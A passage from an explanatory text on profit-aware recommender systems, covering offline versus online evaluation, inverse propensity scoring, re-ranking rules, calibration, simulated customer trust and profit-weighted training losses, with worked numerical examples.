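In a newer study of recommendations themselves, *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, Wilm and Normann (2025) ran their experiment at OTTO, a German online retailer. They trained one neural network with an extra input that sets how much weight it gives to clicks and to orders, so changing the input produces a different ranker without retraining. For two weeks in 2024, they split users into five groups with different settings, and each group received about 5.3 million impressions.

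The study at OTTO used two offline metrics. Recall@20 is the share of users' next clicks that the model had ranked in its top 20. Order density is the share of those correctly predicted items that the user went on to order. Recall predicted the click-through rate, order density predicted the conversion rate after a click, and the product of the two predicted units sold. A 1 per cent rise in recall went with a 0.9 per cent rise in click-through and a 0.2 per cent fall in conversion. Together, these give about 0.7 per cent more purchases per impression, so giving up some order density for more recall was worthwhile at OTTO.

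Even with 26.5 million impressions, these results give limited support to the two metrics, because the five rankers differed only in how they traded off clicks against orders. Any metric that rose steadily as the rankers favoured clicks more would also have predicted click-through. The experiment shows that OTTO can use recall to choose this trade-off, but not that recall would correctly rank two models with different designs.

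### Why a better offline score can fail online

A hold-out test can penalise a recommender for being different from the old one. Users can click only on what the old system showed them, and those clicks become the hidden test data that a new model must predict to score well. Suppose the kitchen shop has never shown a customer its salad bowls. A new model that puts a salad bowl first gets no credit, even if the customer would have bought it. This problem is called exposure bias, and it can arise even without a recommender. On swissinfo.ch, the front page steered readers towards popular stories, and the offline test then rewarded the method that recommended those stories again.

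Hold-out tests also reward recommendations that change nothing. The hidden purchases are ones that customers made without the new model's help, so a perfect score could come from recommending exactly what everyone was going to buy anyway. What the shop gains from a recommendation is the difference between the chance of a purchase with it and the chance without it. Here are invented figures for the second chance, added to the kitchen shop's earlier ones:

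| Item | Chance of purchase if shown | Chance if not shown | Profit per sale (dollars) | Extra profit per showing (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea towel | 0.30 | 0.26 | 2 | 0.08 |
| Chopping board | 0.20 | 0.12 | 5 | 0.40 |
| Cast-iron pan | 0.10 | 0.02 | 8 | 0.64 |

Ranking by relevance puts the towel first, and ranking by relevance times profit puts the board first. But most towel buyers would have found the towel themselves, and recommending the pan earns the shop the most extra money. Similarly, customers' recent views are often a good guide to what they will buy, but recommending recently viewed items at an online DVD retailer slightly reduced total sales compared with showing no recommendations, according to Jannach and Jugovac.

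A hold-out test cannot provide the values in the "if not shown" column. To estimate them, a company has to withhold items from some users at random. Netflix runs experiments that randomise parts of its homepage, and Kellogg Insight's *What Lures Netflix Viewers?* describes how researchers used viewers' choices in those experiments to model how much viewing each title adds.

Clicks can also move from one part of a page to another, as they did at Google News. This is called cannibalisation. Suppose a recommendation box gets 200 clicks a day and the rest of the page gets 800. After a change to the box, it gets 260 and the rest gets 740. A team that measures only its own box will report a 30 per cent gain, although the total is still 1,000 clicks. Even an online test will miss this unless it counts clicks across the whole site.

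Clicks may also be the wrong thing to predict. One Booking.com model learned to recommend hotels very similar to the one a user was viewing. Users clicked on them, presumably to compare them, but then had so many near-identical options that fewer users booked, and bookings fell further as the model got better at predicting clicks.

Many offline gains are too small for users to notice. Motohashi (2019), in *論文解説 150 Successful Machine Learning Models*, slides explaining the Booking.com paper, describes a model that is right 80 per cent of the time. A new model corrects half of its errors but makes new ones in 5 per cent of all cases. The new model is right 85 per cent of the time, but the two give different outputs in only about 15 per cent of cases. All other users have the same experience with either model, which dilutes any average effect. Booking.com therefore compared models only on the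 users for whom they disagreed. As models improve, that group shrinks, and further gains become harder to detect.

Live users also respond to things that offline metrics leave out. When Booking.com deliberately slowed its pages, a 30 per cent increase in delay reduced conversions by about 0.5 per cent, so a more accurate model can lose money if it takes longer to run. Some users seemed to find very accurate predictions unsettling. Layout can matter more than the algorithm. Garcin and colleagues doubled the click-through rate by changing the size and position of the recommendation box, a much larger gain than the context-tree algorithm had produced.

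### Correcting a log with inverse propensity scoring

Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) can correct for exposure bias if the old system chose items partly at random and recorded each item's probability of being shown, called its propensity. IPS uses these propensities to estimate how much value a new policy would have produced.

Suppose the log covers $n$ visits. In visit $j$ the old policy $\pi_0$ knew some facts $x_j$ about the user, showed item $a_j$ and received reward $r_j$, such as the profit on a sale. The new policy $\pi$ would have shown that item with probability $\pi(a_j \mid x_j)$. The estimate of its average reward is

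$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(a_j \mid x_j)}{\pi_0(a_j \mid x_j)}\, r_j .$$

The fraction $\pi/\pi_0$ is the visit's weight. If the new policy would show an item three times as often as the old one did, each logged showing of that item counts three times. The old policy showed an item with frequency $\pi_0$, and multiplying by the weight gives $\pi$, its frequency under the new policy, so the estimate is right on average.

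Let the kitchen shop recommend one item per visit, with the same odds for every customer. Over 1,000 visits, sales match the purchase probabilities exactly:

| Item | Old policy | New policy | Weight | Logged profit (dollars) | Weighted profit (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea towel | 70% | 10% | 1/7 | 420 | 60 |
| Chopping board | 20% | 60% | 3 | 200 | 600 |
| Cast-iron pan | 10% | 30% | 3 | 80 | 240 |
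| Total | | | | 700 | 900 |

The old policy earned 70 cents a visit, and the estimate for the new one is 90 cents. The shop gets this estimate without showing the new policy's recommendations to anyone.

The estimate becomes unreliable when the old policy rarely showed an item that the new one shows often. Suppose the old policy showed the pan in only 1 per cent of visits, and the towel in 79 per cent. The pan's weight rises to 30. The log should now contain about one pan sale, and each sale adds 24 cents to the estimate ($30 \times 8 / 1000$). The true answer is still 90 cents, but there is a 37 per cent chance that the log contains no pan sales, which gives an estimate of about 66 cents, and a 26 per cent chance that it contains two or more, which gives at least 1.14 dollars.

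The variance of the estimate shows why. When the odds are the same for every user, it is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat V) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_a \frac{\pi(a)^2}{\pi_0(a)}\, \mathbb{E}[r^2 \mid a] - V(\pi)^2\right),$$

where $V(\pi)$ is the new policy's true average reward. The old probability is in the denominator, so when it falls to a tenth, that item's term becomes ten times as large. Engineers often cap the weights to limit this. A cap of 10 would make the pan's contribution much steadier, but the estimate would then average 74 cents instead of 90. A cap swaps random error for a systematic one.

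If the old policy never showed an item, IPS can't estimate that item's value, however much data the policy logs. Suppose the new policy would show a copper pot in half of all visits and the board in the other half. The log has no visits with the pot, so the estimate includes only the board's share, which is 50 cents. The estimate would be the same whether the pot earned nothing or $3 a showing, though in the second case the true value would be $2.

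Many recommenders always show the items with the highest scores, which gives every other item a propensity of zero. A platform can fix this by choosing items at random in a small share of visits. But if it picks one of 1,000 candidates at random in 10 per cent of visits, each item except the top-scoring one has a propensity of only 1 in 10,000. The propensity of a whole list is far smaller, because 1,000 items can form about $10^{30}$ ordered lists of ten. To get a usable estimate, engineers have to assume something about how users read a list, for example that a click on one item doesn't depend on the items around it.

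Aouali, Benhalloum and colleagues (2022) are sceptical of such estimates because of assumptions like this. In *Offline Evaluation of Reward-Optimizing Recommender Systems*, they argue that the theoretical guarantees depend on conditions that real platforms can't meet, and they prefer to compare recommenders in simulations. But a simulation can model people's behaviour incorrectly. Krauth and colleagues treat failure in a simulator as strong evidence against a recommender, but don't treat success as proof that it will work in practice.

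IPS also doesn't correct a badly chosen reward. If the log records only clicks on the recommendation box, the estimate will include cannibalised clicks. Recording the profit from the whole visit avoids this, at least for purchases made during that visit. Reinforcement learning from logged data uses the same weights, and large weights cause similar problems there.

### Checking an offline metric against past online tests

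Since offline metrics work in some places and fail in others, a company has to check its own. Published results are a poor substitute. When Zou and Sun collected papers for their survey, they found that even some written entirely by industry researchers relied on public datasets alone, and such datasets often contain no prices or profits. A company that has run online tests for a few years already has better evidence, and can use it like this:

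1. Collect all past online tests, including the failures.
2. For each test, compute the offline metric for both versions, using only data from before the test began.
3. Record the offline change and the online change in the outcome that matters, such as profit per visitor.
4. Calculate the correlation between the two, and count how often they have the same sign.
5. If the metric passes, use it to choose which candidates go into online tests.

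Here are eight invented tests from the kitchen shop:

| Test | Change in NDCG | Change in profit per visitor | Same sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4.0% | +1.2% | Yes |
| B | +3.0% | −0.3% | No |
| C | +2.5% | +0.4% | Yes |
| D | +1.0% | −0.3% | No |
| E | +0.5% | +0.2% | Yes |
| F | −0.5% | +0.3% | No |
| G | −1.5% | −0.6% | Yes |
| H | −3.0% | −0.9% | Yes |

The correlation between offline and online results is 0.74, which looks good, but the signs agree in only five of the eight tests. Eight tests are too few to show whether offline results predict online ones. Wang and colleagues used the Wilson interval, a confidence interval that works for small samples. For five agreements out of eight, it runs from 31 to 86 per cent. Even 16 agreements out of 20 would give a range from 58 to 92 per cent.

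Most companies would not have run tests F, G and H, because their offline changes were negative. Without them, the correlation falls to 0.58. If every tested version had a positive offline change, the rate of matching signs would also be just the share of online tests that succeeded. The same selection could have lowered the correlation at Booking.com. To find out whether versions that score badly offline also do badly online, a company has to test a few of them, preferably on a small share of users.

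Random error in the online results lowers the correlation further. If half of the variation in measured online changes is noise, even a metric that predicted the true changes perfectly would have a correlation of only about 0.71 with the measured ones. Netflix sometimes repeated a test with a surprising result and found that the effect had disappeared. It therefore makes sense to count separately how often offline and online changes have the same sign in tests with a clear online result, as Wang and colleagues did.

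A company with few past tests can create more data with Wilm and Normann's method, which gets five comparable versions from one model and one experiment. For a model with only one objective, the method adds an artificial second one that pushes the model's predictions towards equal scores for every item. The resulting versions range from good to poor, so some customers will get recommendations that the company expects to be worse.

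Another option is to predict online performance from several metrics together. *Predicting Online Performance of News Recommender Systems Through Richer Evaluation Metrics* (Maksai, Garcin and Faltings, 2015) does this with accuracy, diversity, coverage (how much of the catalogue the system recommends) and serendipity (how pleasantly surprising the recommendations are). On swissinfo.ch, accuracy alone had favoured stories that readers already knew. But when many metrics are tried on few tests, a useless one can match the online results by chance. If 36 useless metrics each had an independent 50% chance of matching the sign of each online result, there would be a better than even chance that at least one matched in 15 or more of 20 tests. The company should therefore choose its metric on older tests and check it on newer ones.

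Even an offline metric that passes this check can't replace the online test. Suppose that one candidate in five is better than the current system, and that the metric correctly identifies 80 per cent of the better candidates and 80 per cent of the others. Of 100 candidates, it will select 16 of the 20 good ones and 16 of the 80 bad ones. Half of the candidates that reach an online test will be improvements, compared with a fifth if the team had picked them at random.

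## Re-ranking a finished list by value

A re-ranker is the quickest value-aware recommender to build, because a team can try a new rule without retraining the relevance model. Jannach (2022) writes in *Multi-Objective Recommender Systems* that re-ranking is probably the most common way to balance competing goals.

Netflix used a crude version of this approach when it rented DVDs by post. According to *Recommended for You* (Hosanagar, Krishnan and Ma, 2008), a filter kept the recommender from suggesting new releases, which were in high demand and expensive to stock. A subscriber might get an older film that suited them a little less well but cost Netflix much less to supply.

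### The rules

The product rule is the one the kitchen shop used, with $\hat r_{u,i}$ for the relevance score and $v_i$ for the item's value:

$$s_{u,i} = \hat r_{u,i}\, v_i.$$

A relevance floor $\zeta$ keeps out items that the user is unlikely to want:

$$s_{u,i} = \hat r_{u,i}\, v_i \quad \text{for items with } \hat r_{u,i} \ge \zeta, \text{ and no place in the list for the rest.}$$

The weighted mix adds the two quantities instead of multiplying them:

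$$s_{u,i} = w\,\hat r_{u,i} + (1-w)\,v_i, \qquad 0 \le w \le 1.$$

Here someone first has to put scores and values on similar scales, or profits in dollars will swamp probabilities.

De Biasio and colleagues also list several limits a team can add. A price limit drops items that cost more than the customer tends to spend. One method combines a price limit with a relevance floor and sorts the remaining items by profit alone. On platforms where suppliers pay to promote their products, another method combines relevance with advertising revenue and caps the number of sponsored items in each list.

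Floors, price limits and caps take very little computation. The program removes the items that fail a floor or price limit, sorts the rest, and goes down the list, skipping sponsored items once it has reached the cap. A limit on the total price of the list would be harder to apply, because the best set of items then depends on their combined price.

### Three items under each rule

Suppose a shop is ranking three items for a customer. For the weighted mix, it divides each item's profit by 20 so that the largest becomes 1.

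| Item | Purchase probability | Profit (dollars) | Product rule | Product rule with a floor of 0.05 | Mix, $w = 0.90$ | Mix, $w = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.0950 | 0.0975 |
| B | 0.06 | 3 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.0690 | 0.0645 |
| C | 0.01 | 20 | 0.20 | removed | 0.1090 | 0.0595 |

The product rule ranks them C, B, A. The floor removes C and leaves B ahead of A. The mix puts C first when relevance has a weight of 0.90 and last when the weight is 0.95.

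The mix has two other odd properties. First, it counts C's profit whether or not anybody buys C. If C's purchase probability were zero, it would still score 0.100 at a weight of 0.90 and rank first, whereas the product rule would give it a score of zero. Second, no weight ranks B first, because B beats A only at weights below about 0.71 and beats C only at weights above about 0.94. Yet many shops would want B first, since it earns nearly as much per showing as C and sells six times as often.

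Over 1,000 showings, C brings in \$200 from 10 sales and B brings in \$180 from 60 sales. By choosing C, the shop gains \$20 but loses 50 sales, a gain of 40 cents for each lost sale. If a satisfied buyer is worth more than 40 cents in future business, B is the better choice.

A shop can put this directly into the rule by adding the future worth of a sale, $g$, to the profit:

$$s_{u,i} = \hat r_{u,i}\,(v_i + g).$$

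B comes first when $g$ is between 0.40 and 2, and A comes first when $g$ is above 2. Unlike a floor, this method has no cutoff where a tiny change in the score removes an item. Also, $g$ is a sum of money that a company can try to estimate from repeat purchases.

### Why calibration matters

The product rule needs calibrated scores. A model is calibrated if, among all the showings to which it gives a 1 per cent chance of a purchase, about 1 per cent end in one. Suppose C's true probability is 0.004 rather than 0.01. C then earns 8 cents per showing on average, the least of the three. B is worth more than C whenever C's true probability is below 0.009. An error of a tenth of a percentage point changes C's expected profit by 2 cents, but A's by only a tenth of a cent.

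One common cause of bad calibration is a shortcut in training. Users ignore most of what they see, so engineers often keep every purchase in the log but only a sample of the showings that led to nothing. If they keep one in ten of those, the model learns probabilities that are too high, and small ones are inflated the most. A's 0.10 becomes 0.53, about five times too high. A true 0.004 for C becomes 0.039, nearly ten times too high. The relevance order is still correct, but the product rule now puts C above A. The repair is simple. If the model outputs $q$ and the team kept a share $t$ of the showings without a purchase, the corrected probability is

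$$p = \frac{t\,q}{t\,q + 1 - q}.$$

For other distortions, engineers can fit a curve that turns raw scores into probabilities, using data that the model did not train on. In Platt scaling, a standard method, the curve is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a s + b)}},$$

where $s$ is the raw score and $a$ and $b$ are two fitted numbers. If $a$ is positive, the relevance order doesn't change, but the order by expected profit can.

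A single calibration curve for all items can hide the errors that matter most. If 100,000 showings, each with a predicted purchase probability of 1 per cent, lead to exactly 1,000 purchases, the model looks perfectly calibrated. But suppose 90,000 of the showings were of cheap items, which sold 960 times, and 10,000 were of expensive items, which sold 40 times. The observed rate for the expensive items is 0.4 per cent, so the shop overestimates their expected profit by a factor of 2.5. The shop should check calibration separately in each profit band and, if necessary, fit a separate curve for each. Expensive items need a lot of data for this, because 40 sales from 10,000 showings only narrow the true rate to between about 0.3 and 0.5 per cent.

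Sorting makes these errors worse. An item may reach the top because it is valuable or because the model has overestimated its chance of selling, and for an expensive item a small overestimate is enough. On average, the items that a re-ranker moves up will therefore sell less often than predicted, even if the model is well calibrated across the whole catalogue. The check is worth repeating on the re-ranked lists.

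### Tests on past data and in simulations

The large profit gain in the FoodMart tests was calculated from purchases that people had made without seeing a recommendation, so it doesn't show what happens when customers can turn down a profitable suggestion.

Jannach and Adomavicius (2017), in *Price and Profit Awareness in Recommender Systems*, simulated re-ranking by profit with MovieLens 1M, a public set of film ratings. They gave each film a random profit between \$0 and \$4, averaging \$2. The re-ranker then filled each user's list of ten with the most profitable films whose predicted rating was above a minimum.

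In one version, every user bought a film from the list. A minimum rating of about 4.5 stars out of 5 raised average profit from roughly \$2 to \$3 with almost no loss of accuracy. A minimum of 4 stars raised profit by more than 80 per cent and reduced accuracy by less than 10 per cent.

In the other version, the chance of a purchase fell exponentially as the predicted rating fell. Profit per user peaked at a floor of about 4.5 and dropped at lower floors, because the extra margin no longer made up for the lost sales. Recommending by rating alone earned \$1.30 per user, less than with any of the floors shown. Since the average film earned \$2, about 65 per cent of users must have bought something.

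The random profits made re-ranking easy. With thousands of films and no link between profit and rating, almost every user has some films that are both well liked and profitable. Real catalogues may have fewer such films because new releases, for example, may be what viewers want most and also carry the highest royalties. The best floor also depends on how fast purchases fall off. Jannach and Adomavicius assumed this rate, so a shop would need to measure its own before choosing a floor.

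Customers also care what an item costs them. Kompan, Gaspar and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Customer Price Preference and Product Profit Role in Recommender Systems*, put this into a re-ranking rule and tested it on fashion retail. With $p_i$ for the item's price, $c_i$ for its cost to the shop and $\bar p_u$ for the average price this customer pays, the rule is

$$s_{u,i} = \hat r_{u,i}\left[\left(1+\log_{10}\!\left(0.1+0.9\,\frac{p_i}{c_i}\right)\right)^{\beta} + \left(1+\log_{10}\!\left(0.1+0.9\,\frac{p_i}{\bar p_u}\right)\right)^{\gamma}\right].$$

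The exponent $\beta$ controls the effect of profit, and $\gamma$ controls the effect of an item's price relative to the customer's usual purchases. Both lie between −1 and 1. A negative $\gamma$ moves items that are more expensive than the customer's usual purchases down the list and cheaper ones up.

Suppose a shop sells a \$50 dress that costs it \$25 and a \$200 coat that costs it \$50. They are equally relevant to a customer who usually spends \$50. Under the product rule, the coat scores six times as high because it earns the shop \$150, while the dress earns \$25. The logarithms reduce the effect of a large margin, and with $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = -1$ the dress scores 2.28 and the coat 2.21.

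According to De Biasio and colleagues, accounting for price preferences increased relevance more than accounting for profit reduced it, so the shop and its customers could both gain. Jannach and Adomavicius cite some other evidence that price matters this much. In a fashion retailer's logs, recommendations led to purchases more than twice as often when the items were priced close to those the customer had just been viewing. That analysis was not an experiment, though, and the difference may arise because shoppers who already know what they want look at a narrower range of prices.

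### Trust and long-run profit in a simulation

All of these tests cover one purchase at a time. *Balancing Consumer and Business Value of Recommender Systems* (Ghanem, Leitner and Jannach, 2022) simulated 610 customers and 9,742 films over 1,000 rounds. In each round a customer received ten recommendations and could buy one. The films had random profits between 0 and 5, centred on 2.5, and the provider ranked them by the weighted mix of predicted rating and profit.

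Without social media in the model, a customer's chance of buying equals their trust in the provider. Customers expect any film they buy to be among the best quarter of those they have not yet bought. The model adds the squared difference in stars between the film and the cutoff for that quarter to the customer's good experiences, $\alpha$, if the film is above the cutoff, or to their bad experiences, $\beta$, if it is below. Trust is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. Squaring means that a film one star below the cutoff counts four times as much as a film half a star above it.

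Ghanem and colleagues compared four weights on relevance:

| Weight on relevance | Trust | Total profit after 1,000 rounds, compared with relevance only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (relevance only) | Rises to 0.80–0.85 | – |
| 0.9 | Rises to 0.80–0.85 | About 20% higher |
| 0.5 | Falls after an early rise | About 20% higher |
| 0 (profit only) | Falls almost at once | About 26% lower |

When predicted rating has a weight of 0.9 and profit 0.1, profit mainly affects the order of films with similar predicted ratings. Suppose one film has a predicted rating of 4.8 and a profit of 2, and another has a predicted rating of 4.6 and a profit of 4.5. Their weighted scores are 4.52 and 4.59, so the more profitable film ranks first even though its predicted rating is 0.2 stars lower.

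At the start, the recommenders with weights of 0 and 0.5 earned the most profit, so a company that ended an online test early would have chosen one of them. After 1,000 rounds, the recommenders with weights of 0.5 and 0.9 had earned about the same in total, but by then customers trusted the 0.5 recommender much less and its profit per round had fallen. A company that looked only at total profit would have missed this.

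Ghanem and colleagues also let customers post about the provider on social media and read others' posts. A weight of 0.9 still did about 20 per cent better than relevance alone. The advantage of 0.5 over relevance alone fell to about 15 per cent when customers relied on the posts a little and to 9 per cent when they relied on them heavily. A weight of 0.9 was also ahead of 0.5 by the end when customers expected a film from the best 5 per cent.

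The loss from ranking by profit alone is less certain. It was 26 per cent without social media, 8 per cent with slight reliance on it and 17 per cent with heavy reliance. It is hard to see why a little social media should help a provider that customers distrust. The model also assumes that poor recommendations reduce sales, so it can't be evidence that they do. It probably understates the loss in one respect, because there was no competitor and customers could not leave for good.

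### Spending trust and rebuilding it

A fixed weight treats every customer alike. Hosanagar and colleagues asked whether a shop should change its recommendations according to how much a customer trusts it. In their model, a customer's trust is either high or low. Recommending an item makes it more likely to sell in both cases, but more so when trust is high. The customer's trust is high in the next period if they buy the recommended item, and low otherwise.

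To illustrate the model with invented numbers, suppose a shop sells an everyday coffee with a profit of \$2 and a luxury coffee with a profit of \$6. Without recommendations, the weights in the customer's choice are 1 for the everyday coffee, 0.25 for the luxury coffee and 1 for buying nothing. The chance of each outcome is its weight divided by the sum of the three. A recommendation multiplies a coffee's weight by 4 if trust is high and by 1.5 if it is low.

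| Trust | Recommended coffee | Chance that the customer buys it | Expected profit that week (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Everyday | 76% | 1.81 |
| High | Luxury | 33% | 2.67 |
| Low | Everyday | 55% | 1.64 |
| Low | Luxury | 16% | 1.79 |

Recommending the luxury coffee earns more that week whether trust is high or low. But when trust is low, it leaves only a 16 per cent chance of winning the customer's trust back. In the long run the shop earns the most, \$2.10 a week, by recommending the luxury coffee when trust is high and the everyday coffee when it is low. Always recommending the luxury coffee earns \$1.96 a week, and always recommending the everyday coffee earns \$1.76.

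Hosanagar and colleagues worked out when this policy is best. Let a recommendation multiply an item's weight by $h$ when trust is high and by $l$ when it is low, and let a dollar next period be worth $b$ dollars now. If one item is much more relevant and the other much more profitable, the shop should recommend the relevant item to a distrustful customer when

$$h > \frac{(1+b)\,l - 1/l}{b}.$$

With $l = 1.5$ and a $b$ close to 1, trust has to raise the multiplier to about 2.3. If $b$ is 0.3, the multiplier has to reach about 4.3, so a shop that cares little about the future will keep recommending the profitable item to people who no longer trust it. When trust is high, the profitable item is the better choice only if its margin is large enough to make up for the sales it loses. If the margins are nearly equal, the relevant item is the better choice whether trust is high or low.

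This policy uses up trust by design. In the coffee example, customers are in the high-trust state 45 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent if the shop always recommends the everyday coffee. The policy also relies on trust returning after one good purchase. In the simulation by Ghanem and colleagues, customers remember all their past experiences and distrustful ones rarely buy, so they have few chances to change their minds. If real customers are like that, a steady mix with a small weight on profit is safer than alternating between the two. The shop would also have to know which customers trust it, and a missed purchase is a poor sign of distrust because the customer may just have enough coffee.

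Customers do best in this model if the shop always recommends the most relevant item. When the profitable item's margin is only just high enough to make it worth recommending instead, the shop gains almost nothing and its customers lose more than it gains. With a much larger margin, the shop's gain can exceed their loss. A ban on recommending products to people they don't suit may raise welfare or backfire, according to a separate theoretical model in *Inflated Recommendations* (Peitz, 2025).

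### A field experiment on trust

Panniello, Hill and Gorgoglione (2016), in *The impact of profit incentives on the relevance of online recommendations*, tested re-ranking on real customers in a randomised email experiment. They found that balancing accuracy and profit increased purchasing and did not affect trust.

*Incorporating Profit Margins into Recommender Systems* (Panniello, Gorgoglione and colleagues, 2014), a working paper apparently on the same experiment, gives more detail about the comparison. Some customers received recommendations from an algorithm that took profit into account, and others from a content-based one, which suggests items similar to those a customer has liked before. Both groups used their recommendations about equally and bought about the same amount, but the profit-based algorithm earned the firm more. A survey afterwards found no significant difference in trust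 between the groups.

This is encouraging but not conclusive, because a survey can miss a small loss of trust, and the loss that Ghanem and colleagues simulated builds up over many purchases. The profit-based algorithm also still factored in relevance, so customers had little reason to feel cheated. In the same survey, people who received more accurate and more diverse recommendations reported more trust. Jannach and Adomavicius cite another study in which irrelevant or biased recommendations significantly damaged trust. Together, these results suggest that customers tolerate a profit motive as long as the suggestions are good, and that they may not even be able to detect it.

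### When sellers change their prices

A shop that sells its own stock controls the prices in its ranking formula, but on a marketplace the sellers set them and can react to the ranking. Recommendations can affect a large share of sales. *Recommender systems and competitive harm* (Pires and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2013 McKinsey estimate that they generated 35 per cent of Amazon's sales, although that figure probably includes many purchases that people would have made anyway.

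Suppose a marketplace takes a 10 per cent commission, and two sellers offer similar kettles at \$20. The first kettle has a 5 per cent chance of selling when shown, and the second has a 4.5 per cent chance. If the first seller raises the price to \$30, the chance of a sale falls to 4 per cent. A ranking by relevance would move that kettle below the second. A ranking by expected commission would keep it on top, because it now earns the marketplace an average of 12 cents per showing, up from 10, while the second earns 9. The first seller can charge more without losing the top place, which gives the second seller a reason to raise its price too.

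Competition for a place in the list can also push prices down. Zhou and Zou (2023), in *Competing for Recommendations*, modelled sellers who take the recommender into account when setting prices. In their model, prices first fall and then rise as the marketplace gets better at predicting what each customer likes. A plausible explanation is that a low price can win the recommendation when predictions are rough, but when they are precise, each customer is shown the product that suits them almost regardless of its price. Better predictions can lower profits for both the marketplace and the sellers, and so can always recommending the most profitable product, as the product rule does.

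This is theory, and the direction of the effect will differ between markets. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues find in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Recommendations, and Competition* that recommenders can raise prices and concentrate sales, but can also help competition by matching people to products and saving them the search. A marketplace should not forecast the gain from re-ranking on the assumption that prices will stay the same. An ordinary online test won't reveal the problem, because sellers normally charge every customer the same price, so any change in prices affects both the test and control groups.

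Re-ranking can also give sellers better incentives. Jannach and Adomavicius mention the idea of moving sellers with uncompetitive or customer-unfriendly offers down the list for a long time. A hotel booking site may want to favour slightly more expensive rooms to earn more commission, but Jannach points out that it also has to give every hotel enough exposure, or some owners will stop listing their rooms.

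### When to choose re-ranking

Re-ranking suits a company that knows the value of each item and has to change its rule often. Margins, stock levels and promotions can change daily, and a re-ranker can use the new figures immediately. Re-ranking is also easy to inspect, because the company can save the list before and after and see which items moved. If customers complain, the company can switch the rule off.

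The product rule with a floor is a sensible starting point for a shop with calibrated scores and real margins. The weighted mix suits scores and values that are not in money, but a team has to find the weight by testing. X's feed and ReAlign, both described in 2026, use weighted sums. A similar sum can rank hostile posts lower or serve other social goals, and researchers have tried this in field experiments.

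Whichever rule it uses, the company should start with a small weight on profit and keep a randomly chosen group of customers on the old ranking for months. It should compare how often customers in each group return and how much they spend, because the rules that favored profit most looked best at first in the simulation.

A re-ranker cannot bring back items that an earlier stage has dropped. It also relies on a model whose training gave equal weight to errors on \$1 and \$20 items. Training the model with value in its loss function can address both problems, and De Biasio, Jannach and Navarin (2024) compared this approach directly with re-ranking.

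## Building value into the training objective

Most in-objective methods keep an ordinary loss function and weight each recorded purchase by the profit it earned. If the model fitted its data perfectly, this would give almost the same ranking as multiplying calibrated scores by profit. Real models don't fit perfectly, so the choice between the two approaches depends largely on the kinds of errors the model makes.

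### Weighting purchases by profit

Let $x_{u,i}$ be 1 if user $u$ bought item $i$ and 0 if not, and let the model's score $\hat r_{u,i}$ lie between 0 and 1. A standard loss for such data is binary cross-entropy, which penalises low scores for items that the user bought and high scores for items that they didn't. De Biasio, Jannach and Navarin (2024), in *Model-based approaches to profit-aware recommendation*, multiply the penalty for purchases by the item's profit $v_i$:

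$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{(u,i)} \left[ v_i\, x_{u,i} \log \hat r_{u,i} + (1-x_{u,i}) \log (1-\hat r_{u,i}) \right].$$

If the model gives an item a score of 0.1 and the customer buys it, the ordinary penalty is $-\log 0.1$, or 2.3. Multiplying by the item's profit of \$20 raises the penalty to 46.

They do the same with Bayesian personalised ranking (BPR), a training method that compares pairs of items. Each comparison takes an item $i$ that the user bought and an item $j$ that they didn't, and training pushes the first score above the second:

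$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{(u,i,j)} v_i \ln \sigma(\hat r_{u,i} - \hat r_{u,j}), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Some older recommenders find customers similar to the user, called neighbours, and recommend what they bought. These recommenders have no loss function to weight, but they can account for value when choosing neighbours. One method multiplies each customer's similarity to the user by the total profit on the most profitable items in that customer's history. A customer with a similarity of 0.8 and \$10 of profit scores 8, while one with a similarity of 0.3 and \$40 of profit scores 12. The method would pick the second customer, whose tastes are much less like the user's.

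### What a weighted model learns

Suppose a user buys an item with probability $p$, the log contains very many such cases, and the model is flexible enough to give them their own score $q$. The average weighted cross-entropy is

$$-\left[ v p \log q + (1-p)\log(1-q) \right].$$

The best $q$ is the one at which the derivative is zero, which gives

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = v\,\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad q = \frac{vp}{vp+1-p}.$$

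The fraction $p/(1-p)$ is the odds of a purchase, so the weight multiplies the odds by $v$. Keeping only one in $v$ of the showings that didn't lead to a purchase would have the same effect.

When $p$ is small, $1-p$ is close to 1 and the learned odds are close to $vp$. For items A, B and C in the re-ranking example, these odds are 0.111, 0.191 and 0.202, so the model ranks C first, as the product rule did. The two rankings can differ when purchases are likely. Suppose a grocer's customer has a 50 per cent chance of buying milk, with a profit of \$1, and a 10 per cent chance of buying olive oil, with a profit of \$6. The product rule ranks the oil first, by 0.60 to 0.50, but the weighted loss ranks the milk first, by 1.00 to 0.67.

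Weighted BPR gives the same order as weighted cross-entropy. If purchases are independent, item $i$ appears as the bought item and $j$ as the other with frequency $p_i(1-p_j)$, and the reverse happens with frequency $p_j(1-p_i)$. After weighting these by $v_i$ and $v_j$, the best difference between the scores is

$$\hat r_i - \hat r_j = \ln\frac{v_i p_i}{1-p_i} - \ln\frac{v_j p_j}{1-p_j}.$$

This works only if the weight applies to purchases alone. For star ratings, De Biasio and colleagues suggest multiplying the squared error by profit. That weight applies to every error on an item, whether the score is too high or too low, so it cancels out. The best score is still the average rating, and a flexible model would rank the items the same way without the weight.

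Another of their proposals adds profit as a separate term:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\alpha \sum_{(u,i,j)} \ln \sigma(\hat r_{u,i} - \hat r_{u,j}) - (1-\alpha)\sum_{(u,i)} v_i.$$

As printed, the profit term has no effect on training. Training follows the gradient, which measures how the loss changes when the model's parameters change. The profits are fixed numbers, so their sum has a gradient of zero, leaving ordinary BPR multiplied by a constant. Multiplying each $v_i$ by the model's score for the item would give the term a nonzero gradient. The experiments did not include this loss or the one for star ratings.

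Since a perfect model would gain almost nothing from weighted training, any advantage must come from the limits of real models. For example, a model that describes each customer with a single number can record how much they like tea towels or how much they like pans, but not both. With ordinary training, it learns whichever preference explains more purchases, and with weighted training, whichever explains more profit. If ordinary training leaves out the taste for pans, re-ranking can't recover it.

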